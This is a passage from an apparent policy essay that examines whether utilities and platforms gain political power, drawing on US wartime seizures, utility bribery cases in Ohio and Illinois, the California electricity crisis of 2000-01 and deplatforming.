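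Time magazine later reported the director general's estimate that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months. The government spent another $536 million guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after it returned the lines. It also advanced most of the $1.2 billion spent on track and equipment during federal control, but the companies later bore most of that cost.

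Fair compensation gives owners less reason to resist, but it also makes seizure a weaker punishment. In the earlier worked example, an operator that stopped its service risked losing $10 billion of assets. If the state borrowed those assets and paid for their use, the operator would lose much less. Seizure would then protect the government mainly by restoring the service quickly, which would leave the operator with nothing to bargain over. The government could still prosecute the managers.

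Labour disputes played a larger part in the telegraph and telephone seizure. Western Union, the largest telegraph company, had rejected a federal labour board's proposal to let its workers join a union, and telegraph operators were threatening to strike. As it had with the railroads, the government kept the existing managers and staff, but put them under the Postmaster General (U.S. Government, 1918). A company that thought its compensation was too low could take 75% of the president's offer immediately and sue for the rest.

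Labour disputes led to more than four dozen seizures during the Second World War (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in response to a wave of 1,200 strikes (National WWII Museum, *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*). The act let the president seize a plant if a labour dispute would unduly impede the war effort. The government had to return the plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency.

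Most owners went along with these seizures, but Sewell Avery, who ran the mail-order company Montgomery Ward, did not. He refused to renew a union contract in Chicago or obey the War Labor Board, and workers went on strike in April 1944. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the commerce secretary to seize the company's Chicago facilities. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out.

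The government returned the property less than two weeks later. In a Gallup poll, about 60% of Americans called the seizure a mistake. It gave officials limited control, because Avery could still manage most of the company's business by telephone. After another strike in December, the government seized the company's operations in nine cities and held them until October 1945. A trial court ruled that the seizure was unlawful and an appeals court disagreed, but the government gave the property back before the Supreme Court could rule.

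Avery was defending control over his own workforce. He did not threaten to stop deliveries unless Roosevelt changed some unrelated policy, and neither did the owners in the other cases described here. Most American seizures of private companies in the first half of the twentieth century involved labour disputes, according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*. These seizures are good evidence that a government can take control of a large industry within days if it has legal authority and the staff keep working. They are much weaker evidence that fear of seizure has stopped owners from making political threats, because the owners may never have considered making any.

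### The steel mills and the limits of the president's power

The steel seizure also began with a labour dispute. The steelworkers' union called a national strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the mills. The secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

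In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, six of the nine justices ruled against Truman. A president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and the majority found that Truman had it from neither. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It called the procedure in one of these laws, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

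Congress rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants to prevent strikes. Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 that authorised seizures of industrial or communications facilities. Congress always attached conditions to them, such as a time limit, a particular kind of emergency or a requirement to return the property once the danger had passed.

The ruling limits what a president can do alone, but Congress can still authorise a seizure. Wilson already had a suitable law in 1917, so he could take over the railroads two days after announcing it. Federal control of the telegraphs and telephones began 15 days after Congress passed its resolution. A president without a suitable law would have to wait for Congress, which might refuse, and the delay could matter during a blackout.

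Courts can also be too slow to protect an owner from an unlawful seizure. A trial judge ordered an end to the steel seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day, so the government controlled the mills for almost eight weeks in total. In an electricity dispute, the government might need only a few days to restore supply, and the operator would then lose its leverage even if a court later ruled in its favour.

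Steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks after the Supreme Court's decision. The government had told the courts that even a brief interruption to steel production would endanger the nation. The strike did serious economic damage, but the country kept fighting in Korea, so the government seems to have overestimated the danger. Officials who make the same mistake about a threatened blackout might seize the company hastily, or give in to a demand they could have resisted.

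### The emergency powers now available

American presidents now rely more on compulsory orders than on seizure. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has repeatedly renewed, lets them require companies to accept national defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Officials have threatened to use the act against the AI company Anthropic. The original act also let the president requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

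Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to the powers that Wilson used in 1918. After proclaiming a war, a public disaster or another national emergency, the president can let a federal department use or control radio stations. A 1942 amendment extended this power to telephone and telegraph networks, but only during a war or threat of war and for up to six months afterwards. Congress wrote these provisions before cloud computing existed, and it is unclear whether they would cover a cloud provider's data centres.

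The main federal emergency authority over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In a war or an emergency such as a power shortage, the energy secretary can order companies to generate electricity, deliver it or connect their networks. If the companies cannot agree on what they should be paid, the federal energy regulator can decide.

The Energy Department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act in 2025 and 2026 to keep power plants running. In May 2025, for example, about a week before the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to close it, the department ordered the plant to stay open for 90 days. The department then renewed the order. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the policy in court, arguing that there was no real emergency.

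These 202(c) orders show that officials can stop an operator from closing a plant, at least for a while. But the owners wanted to retire old plants and were not using the closures to win political concessions. They also obeyed, so the government did not have to find anyone else to run the equipment. An operator that had already decided to defy its duty to serve might ignore an order too.

None of these laws gives the president a general power to take over the electricity grid in peacetime, though a few older laws cover particular facilities. A 1920 law lets him take over a federally licensed hydroelectric project if national safety requires it, and a 1948 law lets him seize a factory whose owner refuses a priority order for the armed forces. Many state governors can also commandeer private property in an emergency. If none of these powers applied, Congress would need to pass a new law, as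 Senator Robert Taft expected it to do if a strike ever threatened the whole country.

### Why seizure depends on the staff

A government can gain legal control of a network by signing an order, but it still needs people who know how to operate it. Many of the workers at Montgomery Ward and the steel mills had good reason to cooperate with the seizures. Roosevelt was enforcing a labour board's decision in favour of the Chicago union, and the steelworkers hoped that Truman would raise their pay.

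Seizure worked less well when the workers were resisting. In April 1919, while the Postmaster General controlled the telephone system, thousands of operators in New England went on strike for higher wages. Most telephone service there stopped, and the government agreed to a pay rise within a week. Under federal control, the strike put pressure directly on the government instead of on a private employer.

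Coal miners struck against the government in 1946 after it had seized their mines. Truman seized 28 industrial properties in labour disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, according to the Independent Institute, and some of these seizures covered whole industries. He took over most of the country's soft-coal mines during a strike in May 1946. His interior secretary then signed a contract that gave the miners higher pay and a welfare fund, but they walked out again in November. Soldiers could have guarded the mines, but the government could not easily have replaced several hundred thousand miners. A judge fined the union $3.5 million and its leader, John L. Lewis, $10,000, and Lewis called off the strike in December. The Supreme Court later upheld Lewis's fine and reduced the union's.

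The miners' demands were about pay and working conditions, so their success does not count as political power in the sense used here. But a workforce united behind a political demand could make a seizure almost useless in the same way.

An owner may also be able to undermine a seizure remotely. Avery needed only a telephone and managers who would take his calls. Soldiers at a cloud provider's data centre might not give the government control of the service running there if the provider locked out its local staff from abroad, or if AI systems ran the service. Officials would need the passwords and encryption keys, and people who could use them before someone else changed them.

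## How utilities influence politics without threatening to cut supply

Utilities seldom give a government reason to seize them. To influence officials, they usually hire lobbyists, fund election campaigns and offer expert advice. A few have paid bribes.

Influence differs from coercion in what happens after a refusal. If a bill that a utility lobbied for fails, the utility keeps supplying power and its lobbyists try again the following year, perhaps with a larger donation, whereas a utility that was blackmailing legislators would cut off the power.

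Some kinds of pressure are harder to classify, such as a company's threat to finance a senator's rival if she votes against its bill. Bachrach and Baratz would call this power because it threatens her with a loss. But a casino or a drug company could make the same threat, and it would work even if nobody depended on either of them, so it counts here as influence.

### Why a regulated monopoly lobbies

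Unlike a bakery, which can raise its profits by baking better bread, a regulated utility depends mostly on officials for its profit, although it can also cut its costs between price reviews. In the earlier pricing example, an extra percentage point of allowed return was worth $15 million a year. If the company spent $5 million on lobbying and won that extra point, it would recover the money in four months.

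A monopoly also keeps the whole benefit of its lobbying, whereas a firm in a competitive industry shares the benefit with rivals that paid nothing. Even without lobbying, officials have to listen to a monopoly because they rely on its engineers.

### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

FirstEnergy is a utility holding company based in Akron, Ohio. By 2017, Perry and Davis-Besse, two nuclear plants owned by one of its subsidiaries, were struggling to compete with cheap natural gas. Ohio's legislators declined to subsidise the plants that year, and FirstEnergy responded by helping to elect different legislators.

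FirstEnergy secretly gave about $60 million to a political operation run by Larry Householder, a Republican state representative in Ohio. According to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*, the money helped his chosen candidates win seats in 2018 and helped him become speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. Power Magazine reported that in July the legislature passed House Bill 6, a $1.3 billion bailout for two nuclear plants. That is about $22 for every dollar FirstEnergy spent. The law also guaranteed some of the company's revenue, subsidised two old coal plants, and weakened the state's requirements for renewable energy and energy efficiency.

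Opponents petitioned to put a repeal to the voters, but it never reached the ballot. Prosecutors say Householder's side spent $38 million of the money on a dirty-tricks campaign against the petition.

The money went through non-profits that do not have to name their donors, called 501(c)(4) groups after their section of the tax code. FirstEnergy's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio required the company to publish a statement that it had used such groups to conceal payments to officials.

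FirstEnergy's subsidiary did make something like a withdrawal threat. In 2018 it gave notice that it would close the nuclear plants, and it cancelled the closures after the bill passed. Local officials feared losing jobs and tax revenue. But the regional grid operator had found that the grid could stay reliable without the plants, so the closures would not have cut off Ohio's electricity. The subsidiary was also bankrupt and may have been unable to keep running the plants without help. Even if the notice was a threat, the company was making a demand about its own business.

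The bribery became public in July 2020, when federal agents arrested Householder. In 2023, a jury convicted him and Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former chairman of the state Republican Party, of racketeering. Householder received 20 years in prison and Borges five, and two other political operatives pleaded guilty, according to AP's *Jury deliberating in corruption trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026).

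FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had conspired to bribe officials, and agreed to pay $230 million. Half went to the federal government and half to a programme that helps Ohioans with their utility bills, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*). The company could not recover the penalty from its customers. In 2024 it agreed to pay another $20 million to avoid prosecution by the state.

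The $60 million and these two penalties add up to $310 million, less than a quarter of what the bailout was worth. The comparison is rough because it leaves out lawsuits by investors, and the nuclear business became a separate company in 2020. If the law had survived, the scheme might have made money even after prosecutors exposed it. The investment failed because the law did not last. A judge blocked the nuclear charge just before customers were due to start paying it, and in March 2021 the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy and the revenue guarantee. Customers kept subsidizing the coal plants until another law ended that subsidy in 2025. Neither repeal restored the old renewable and efficiency requirements.

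Ohio has had more trouble convicting the executives. The state charged Chuck Jones, FirstEnergy's former chief executive, and Michael Dowling, its former chief lobbyist, over $4.3 million that the company paid to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became the state's top utility regulator. FirstEnergy has admitted that it paid the money in return for official favours. Jones and Dowling deny bribery, and their lawyers say the payment was meant to settle a debt to Randazzo's clients but Randazzo stole it. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died in 2024.

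The jury in the corruption trial of two former FirstEnergy executives could not agree after more than eight days of deliberation in March 2026 (AP, *Jury can’t reach verdict in corruption trial of 2 ex-FirstEnergy executives*, 2026). In June a grand jury indicted the two men again, on a combined 22 felony counts, and they still faced separate federal charges (WVXU, *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial*, 2026). The state scheduled their retrial for January 2027. John Kulewicz, who was elected attorney general in November, had promised to go ahead with it (WVXU, *House Bill 6 bribery case is driving this year's Ohio AG race*, 2026).

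### Commonwealth Edison and Michael Madigan

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the Chicago company that survived Samuel Insull's ruin, spent far less and got results for longer. It sought to influence Michael Madigan, who was speaker of the Illinois House for all but two of the years from 1983 to 2021 and could decide which bills came to a vote.

From 2011 ComEd paid five of Madigan's political allies a total of $1.3 million over eight years, through other firms, for hardly any work. The company also paid $1.8 million to a law firm led by another ally, according to NPR Illinois' *Former Illinois House Speaker Michael Madigan asks U.S. Supreme Court to hear* (2026). Illinois passed major energy laws in 2011, 2013 and 2016. The 2011 law changed how the state set electricity prices, in ComEd's favour, and prosecutors pointed out that ComEd had completed its contract with the law firm one day before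 the final vote.

In 2020 ComEd admitted trying to influence Madigan by arranging jobs and contracts for his associates, and agreed to pay a $200 million fine. Prosecutors estimated that the company had expected to gain more than $150 million from the legislation.

In February 2025 a jury convicted Madigan on 10 counts, including bribery conspiracy and wire fraud. It acquitted him on seven and could not agree on six. He received seven and a half years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in April 2026 (CBS News, *Appeals court upholds former Illinois House Speaker Michael Madigan's corruption conviction*). He then asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and the justices scheduled his petition for their conference on 4 December (Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*).

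ComEd's former chief executive, Anne Pramaggiore, and the lobbyist Michael McClain fared differently on appeal. A jury convicted both in 2023, but the Supreme Court then narrowed the bribery law that prosecutors had used, and in June 2026 the appeals court ordered a new trial. CBS News' *Possible ComEd 4 retrial up in the air* reports that the judges stressed that the government's evidence was strong and that they were not calling the two innocent. By late October both were discussing plea deals with prosecutors, according to Bott's *Ex-ComEd CEO, Lobbyist Signal Plea Deal Over Retrial* (2026).

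Madigan's lawyers argue that ComEd was only currying favour, as constituents do every day. CBS News' *Madigan's high-powered appeals team urges 7th Circuit to overturn former speaker's conviction* reports that they also pointed to evidence that his deputies had spent months cutting down the company's demands before each of the three laws passed. The jury and the appeals court did not accept that this made the payments innocent. But the evidence is still relevant to ComEd's power, because it suggests that the company was paying for a hearing from someone who could and did refuse part of what it wanted.

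### PG&E's defeat at the ballot box

PG&E tried to win over voters instead of legislators. In California, a city or county can set up its own electricity service or buy power on behalf of its residents and send it over the existing company's wires. PG&E stood to lose customers either way, so it sponsored Proposition 16, a constitutional amendment on the June 2010 ballot that would have required local governments to win a two-thirds vote before starting or expanding such a service.

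PG&E spent about $46 million on the campaign, and its opponents had a tiny fraction of that, but slightly more than 52% of voters rejected the proposal. PG&E spent roughly $18 per vote in favour, and the measure did badly in much of the company's own service area. More than twenty local power-buying programmes now operate in California, many in PG&E's area.

PG&E had to persuade millions of voters, many of whom already disliked the company and all of whom could see who was paying for the advertisements. ComEd needed the goodwill of only one House speaker and could keep its payments quiet. In Ohio, FirstEnergy's money helped prevent the kind of public vote that PG&E lost. These three cases suggest, but do not prove, that a utility's money is most effective when few people make the decision and the public pays little attention.

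### Limits on lobbying at customers' expense

Customers may pay for a utility's lobbying without knowing it. If the invented company from earlier counted its $5 million of lobbying as an operating cost, the price of each of its 5 billion kilowatt-hours would rise by a tenth of a cent. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $10 for the lobbying. If the lobbying won the extra percentage point of return, the household would pay another $30.

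American regulators have long refused to let utilities charge customers for direct lobbying. But companies have often charged them for related costs, such as dues to trade associations that lobby for the companies. Enforcement also depends on utilities recording their spending honestly, and federal auditors found that FirstEnergy had recorded lobbying costs in accounts used to set customers' rates.

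In 2023 Colorado, Connecticut and Maine passed broader laws that ban utilities from charging customers for lobbying, trade association dues and some other costs. Shareholders must pay instead, but companies can still lobby, and in the example lobbying would still be well worth the cost. PG&E said that its shareholders had paid for the Proposition 16 campaign, so such a ban would not have prevented it.

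### Is lasting influence a form of political power?

One view is that a company that has to buy votes cannot order politicians to do what it wants. This explains why FirstEnergy needed $60 million, a new speaker and a campaign against a referendum to get its subsidy, and why it could not keep the subsidy or stay out of court once the payments became public.

But a company that could credibly threaten to cut supply might still prefer bribery. ComEd spent about $3 million on Madigan's allies over eight years, and a blackout would have cost it far more. The bribes are therefore little evidence about whether a threat would have worked.

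Others would say that lasting influence over energy policy is political power, since a corrupt law can raise a household's bills even if nobody threatens to cut off its electricity. Influence can also outlast a scandal. The Environmental Law & Policy Center (2021), an advocacy group, complained that FirstEnergy's $230 million penalty was small for a company that had made $1.1 billion the year before. WOWO's *JobsOhio Board Chairman Josh Rubin to Be Deposed in FirstEnergy Civil Lawsuit* reported that in 2023 Ohio's governor appointed one of his longtime advisers, who had also lobbied for FirstEnergy, to chair the state's private development agency. Such appointments are lawful and common. The weaker renewable and efficiency rules were still in force in November 2026, when Ohio elected a governor who had promised to reinstate such standards. She will need the support of the legislature, which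 Republicans still control (Kowalski, *The GOP lost its iron grip on Ohio*).

This view describes energy policy better than the claim that utilities merely petition those in charge, but it is less convincing as an argument that dependence gives operators power. Captive customers provide steady revenue, and regulation gives a utility a reason to spend some of it on politics, but the influence comes from money and access, which other rich industries also have. Madigan also sought business for his private law firm from property developers, who had no service to cut off.

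The companies' demands were also narrow. FirstEnergy wanted subsidies and a revenue guarantee, ComEd wanted more favorable rules for setting its prices, and PG&E wanted fewer competitors. Enron mostly lobbied about the markets in which it traded. A utility's own business can involve a great deal of public policy, since weaker renewable and efficiency standards affect the climate as well as its sales. But the companies did not use these campaigns to try to run the courts, the police or the schools.

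Householder's election as speaker came closest to giving FirstEnergy wider political influence, because a speaker has a say in every bill. FirstEnergy admitted paying for help with nuclear legislation and other company priorities, but a politician who owed the company his position might have done more if it had asked.

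## How power sellers exploited California in 2000 and 2001

Unlike FirstEnergy and ComEd, which paid politicians and kept the power on, some companies appear to have held electricity back in California in 2000 and 2001. Sellers earned billions of dollars from the high prices that followed. The average price of a megawatt-hour on the state's wholesale market, roughly what an American household uses in a month, rose from $26 in June 1999 to $132 in June 2000 and $386 in December 2000.

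### The market that California designed

A 1996 law restructured the business of three private utilities, PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, which served almost three-quarters of California's electricity users. Legislators wanted power stations to compete on price. The plan seemed sensible because western states then had about 20% more generating capacity than they needed, according to *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office.

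The utilities kept their nuclear and hydroelectric plants but sold their gas-fired ones, mostly to five companies from other states: AES, Duke, Dynegy, Mirant and Reliant. They then had to buy the rest of their power on short-term markets, mainly a daily auction run by the new Power Exchange. Sellers offered power for each hour of the next day. The Exchange accepted the cheapest offers until it had enough power, then paid all the accepted sellers the price of the highest offer it had accepted. The Independent System Operator (ISO), which ran the grid, held another auction for last-minute purchases. The rules discouraged the utilities from signing long-term contracts, which would have fixed some of their costs in advance.

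The state also froze retail prices, at about $60 a megawatt-hour for the power itself. Officials expected wholesale prices of about $30, and the utilities were supposed to use the difference to pay off old investments. When wholesale prices passed $60, the utilities lost money on the power they bought, and their customers had no reason to use less. In San Diego, where the freeze had already ended, customers paid three times as much for power in the summer of 2000 as a year earlier. They cut their use, but the legislature restored the freeze in September.

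After the restructuring, the utilities still had to supply everyone, but they no longer owned enough plants to do it. The new owners of their former plants had no general duty to run them.

### How a seller gains by idling a plant

Suppose a company owns two 1,500-megawatt plants and produces power at a cost of $55 per megawatt-hour. The table adapts an example from *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002).

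| | Both plants run | One idle, supply tight | One idle, supply ample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price per megawatt-hour | $60 | $96 | $63 |
| Megawatt-hours sold in an hour | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Profit per megawatt-hour | $5 | $41 | $8 |
| Profit in an hour | $15,000 | $61,500 | $12,000 |

When supply is tight, the auction has to replace the idle plant with much more expensive ones, and the company quadruples its profit by selling half as much, but when supply is ample, the price barely moves and the company loses $3,000 an hour. The company can get the same result without switching off its second plant, by asking so much for that plant's power that nobody buys it. Economists call this economic withholding.

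The company can do this without conspiring with its rivals, although they also benefit from the higher price. If buyers need 20,000 megawatt-hours in that hour, they pay an extra $720,000, about fifteen times what the company gains by idling the plant.

A seller that has already sold its power at a fixed price has an incentive to keep its plants running. If the company had promised 2,700 of its 3,000 megawatts in advance, idling a plant would force it to buy 1,200 megawatts at $96 to meet that commitment, and it would lose about $50,000 an hour. Duke had apparently sold about 90% of its potential output in advance, and Joskow and Kahn found no evidence that it withheld any.

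They did find evidence against the other companies. During 96 hours in June 2000, the price covered the running costs of nearly every gas plant and no grid bottleneck kept southern power from flowing north. The main gas plants in southern California could have produced about 11,300 megawatts in those hours but averaged 7,400. Reserves the ISO had asked companies to keep ready could explain at most 1,300 megawatts of the gap. If breakdowns caused the rest, almost a quarter of the capacity was out of order, compared with a historical average of 7.5%.

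This evidence has limits. Southern California Edison, one of the buyers, commissioned the research. If every unit that produced nothing in a given hour really was broken, the June gap shrinks to about 1,800 megawatts, and reserves could account for three-quarters of that and for all of the remaining gap in August. But hydroelectric plants and imports probably supplied some of the reserves, which would leave more of the gap unexplained. Duke's southern plants also ran at 94% of capacity in the same June hours, so the companies that had more to gain from high prices would have needed unusually bad luck with breakdowns.

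Federal prosecutors later charged a Reliant subsidiary for shutting down plants in June 2000 to push up prices. It agreed in 2007 to pay $22 million and avoided a trial.

### What Enron did

Enron, a trading company in Houston, became the best-known villain of the crisis, but it owned hardly any power stations in California. It mostly exploited the market's rules. Its own lawyers described the schemes in memos in December 2000, including the nicknames its traders used:

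- **Death Star:** Enron scheduled power to flow around a loop, and the ISO paid it for relieving a congested line although no power had been added or removed.
- **Ricochet:** Enron bought power in California, sent it to another state on paper, and sold it back to the ISO as an import, which could escape the state's price cap.
- **Fat Boy:** Enron exaggerated how much power its customers would use, then collected the last-minute price for the surplus.
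- **Get Shorty:** Enron sold reserves that it did not have and expected to buy them more cheaply later.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity prices, investigated, and its staff's final report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets*, concluded that many such schemes had broken the market's rules against gaming. It also estimated that Enron made more than $500 million in 2000 and 2001 by speculating through its trading website, EnronOnline. Enron was a party to every deal on the site, so it knew far more about the market than its competitors did.

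The staff treated inflated bids and economic withholding as a separate problem. They wanted Dynegy, Mirant, Reliant, and AES and its marketing partner Williams to justify their prices from May to October 2000. The list also included Enron and two public bodies, Los Angeles's city-owned utility and the federal Bonneville Power Administration. The investigation did not cover plants that owners had switched off.

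### How much of the price rise came from market power

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what prices would have been if companies had run every plant that could cover its running costs at the market price. For each hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they took the electricity California used, subtracted the output of nuclear, hydroelectric and similar plants, and allowed for imports, which would have been smaller at lower prices. They then ranked the gas plants by running cost, including fuel and pollution permits, and took the cost of the last plant needed to meet the remaining demand as the competitive price. They repeated the calculation 100 times for each hour with different random plant breakdowns.

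The cost of market power was the difference between the actual and competitive prices, multiplied by the amount of power traded. The figures below cover June to October of each year.

| Part of wholesale spending | 1999 | 2000 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs in a competitive market | $0.95 billion | $2.43 billion | 21% |
| Extra earnings of cheaper plants in a competitive market | $0.71 billion | $2.10 billion | 20% |
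| Market power | $0.38 billion | $4.45 billion | 59% |
| Total | $2.04 billion | $8.98 billion | 100% |

The second row exists because every seller receives the same price. A plant that is cheap to run earns more when a more expensive one sets that price, even if no seller withholds power.

Sellers seem to have been no more aggressive in 2000 than in the two previous years, since their markup at a given level of demand on California's gas plants was about the same. But late-summer demand on those plants rose from about 5,700 megawatts in 1999 to 10,000 in 2000, mainly because imports had almost halved. As a result, there were many more hours in which sellers could profit by withholding power.

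The method counts every failure to reach the competitive price as market power, even when confusion or bad judgement caused it. The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* also objects to comparing prices with running costs, because nobody would build a plant that could never recover its construction costs. This is a good reason not to treat every markup as an abuse, but it does not explain why an owner would leave a working plant idle when running it would earn money. Borenstein and colleagues also found almost no markup from December to April, when power was plentiful, so they probably had not overlooked a large cost of running the plants.

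The main rival explanation is that power was scarce. Farmer and colleagues point to hot weather, fast economic growth and a loss of hydroelectric power across the West. Natural gas rose from about $3.50 per thousand cubic feet in April 2000 to more than $6 in November, and pollution permits became much more expensive. The researchers also argue that the retail price freeze made matters worse, because even a small drop in consumption would have prevented some of the disruption.

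After allowing for gas prices, imports, demand and costly permits, Joskow and Kahn estimated that the competitive price in August 2000 was at most about $105, while the actual average was $166. Drought also made it more profitable to idle a plant, so scarcity and market power reinforced each other. FERC's staff concluded that the shortage and the flawed market design were the root causes, and that manipulation would have failed without them.

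Sellers also had some control over the price of gas. FERC's staff found that Reliant's rapid buying and selling at a trading hub on the California border raised the local gas price by about $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000. Several traders also gave false prices to the publications that compiled gas price indices. The worst of the gas price rise came after the period Borenstein and colleagues studied, so it has little effect on their estimate.

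### Blackouts and bankruptcy

PG&E cut off 100,000 customers in San Francisco on 14 June 2000 because it was short of power. By the end of the year, PG&E and Southern California Edison were running out of credit. Some generators now also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold back power, and stopped selling because they feared the utilities would not pay. The federal energy secretary ordered generators outside California to sell to the state.

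In January 2001 the ISO ordered rolling blackouts, which briefly cut off one area after another, and the Power Exchange closed. Governor Gray Davis told the state's Department of Water Resources to buy power on the utilities' behalf. The department signed contracts lasting up to 20 years, and the state authorised $13 billion of bonds to pay for electricity. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in April. Wholesale prices averaged more than $300 per megawatt-hour in the first four months of the year, ten times their level in 1998 and 1999, according to *California's Electricity Crisis* (Joskow, 2001).

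Officials disagreed about whether the blackouts were necessary. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Report on Wholesale Electric Generation Investigation* (2002) examined the output of the five big generators and concluded that most of the blackouts could have been avoided if the generators had sold all their available power, according to Knowledge Problem's *California Puc Study Of 2000-2001 Blackouts Adds Little Substance*, which criticises the study. The commission was hardly neutral, since it had helped to design the market.

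In June 2001 FERC set a limit on wholesale prices across the western states, based on the cost of the most expensive generation in California. Weisenmiller, McClary and colleagues (2001) report in *California* that by late September the price was about $30, far below the federal limit of about $90, and that the state had got through the summer without another rolling blackout. Mild weather, lower demand and cheaper gas also helped, so it is hard to say how much the limit achieved. California was left with long-term contracts priced well above the market.

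### Why the response took a year

California could not order the generators to charge less, because federal law makes FERC responsible for ensuring that wholesale prices are "just and reasonable", while states control most retail prices. FERC had let companies charge market prices if they could show that they lacked market power, and it was slow to abandon that policy. In December 2000 it imposed only "soft" price limits, which sellers could exceed in some circumstances.

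The ISO had a price cap, which it lowered from $750 to $250 over the summer of 2000. But sellers knew it would pay more in an emergency, which probably encouraged some of them to wait for one. They could also sell to neighbouring states that had no cap. A cap covering the whole West, which only the federal government could impose, removed much of that incentive.

The state was slow to use the powers it did have. Market monitors had warned about problems since 1998, and in June 1999 an ISO committee recommended giving the utilities more freedom to sign long-term contracts. Regulators first raised PG&E's and Edison's retail prices in January 2001, seven months after wholesale prices rose above them. An earlier increase would have been unpopular, and it would have helped pay sellers who many officials thought were cheating.

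Governor Davis threatened to seize power plants but never did. In February 2001 he commandeered some contracts that entitled the utilities to cheap power, because the Power Exchange was about to sell them to cover the utilities' debts. Duke sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that he had interfered with federal authority over electricity sales. His emergency powers were therefore less useful against wholesale sellers than they might have been against a local utility.

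It was also hard to prove what the sellers had done. An owner could say that a plant had broken down, and the ISO's rules did not penalize plants for being unavailable. FERC did not begin its main investigation until February 2002, and its staff finished in March 2003.

### Taking money without giving orders

Refunds were slow as well. In March 2001 FERC told 13 suppliers to return $69 million for January, a tiny fraction of the crisis's cost. Its main refund case covered only sales from October 2000 onward, which left out the summer, when Borenstein and colleagues attributed more than $4 billion in costs to market power. Later settlements came to billions of dollars. Powerex, a trading company owned by British Columbia's public utility, settled for $750 million in 2013. Three Enron traders pleaded guilty to crimes related to the California schemes. Enron itself had gone bankrupt in December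 2001 after investors learned that it had hidden debts and inflated its profits, so accounting fraud brought the company down, rather than California's government.

The crisis hurt Davis badly. Voters re-elected him in November 2002 but removed him in a special election in October 2003 and replaced him with Arnold Schwarzenegger. They were also angry about a large budget deficit and a higher car tax, so the crisis was only one reason for his removal. Although the power sellers damaged Davis, none is known to have demanded that he appoint someone, drop a prosecution or change a policy unrelated to electricity in return for supplying power. The sellers got higher prices, which fits Wagner's point that companies usually use their leverage to get better economic terms.

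The sellers' enormous market power led California to borrow billions of dollars and start buying electricity itself, which it would not otherwise have done. But these decisions concerned the supply and price of electricity, so they do not meet the test for political power.

It would have been hard for the power sellers to turn their hold over the market into political power. A company was indispensable mainly when supply was tight, and those periods lasted long enough to raise auction prices but not to negotiate with a governor. Withholding power also worked best when it looked like a breakdown. A political threat has to be open, and an open threat would have given FERC, prosecutors and the courts the proof they spent years looking for.

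## Deplatforming and payment blockades

An online platform or a card network can cut off a single customer and keep serving everyone else, whereas everyone who relied on California's grid was exposed to the shortage when generators held back power. Deplatforming means removing a person or organisation from an online service, for example by closing an account or refusing to host a website. In a payment blockade, card networks, payment processors or banks refuse to move money to a particular recipient.

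In January 2021 Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended President Donald Trump while he was still in office. The suspensions are perhaps the strongest evidence that platforms hold political power, because no court had ordered them and voters could not reverse them. A spokesman for Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, said she considered them problematic because lawmakers, not company managers, should set the limits of free speech.

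Cutting off one customer also avoids many of the problems that make a blackout a poor threat. The operator loses only that customer's business, other customers have little reason to object, and most platforms have no duty to serve.

But power over a customer, the ability to ruin it or change its behaviour by refusing service, is different from power over a government. Trump was a customer who also headed a government, so what matters is whether his suspension changed what the government did. (Meta's blocking of news in Australia and Canada and the use of Starlink in Ukraine are closer to threats against a government.)

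### WikiLeaks and the card networks

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing 250,000 secret American diplomatic cables. Within days Amazon stopped hosting its website, reportedly under pressure from American politicians, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling its donations (*WikiLeaks ditched by MasterCard, Visa. Who's next?*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2010).

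Losing Amazon did little lasting damage, because WikiLeaks moved to other hosts and supporters put up hundreds of copies of the site. Losing the payment companies hurt much more. WikiLeaks said its monthly donations fell from over €100,000 in 2010 to between €6,000 and €7,000 in 2011, and it temporarily stopped publishing to raise money. The blockade may not explain the whole fall, because most banks still allowed transfers. A German foundation that collected money for WikiLeaks had received nearly $900,000 through PayPal in 2010 and another $960,000 by bank transfer, according to Truthout. Some donors may have lost interest after a year of heavy publicity.

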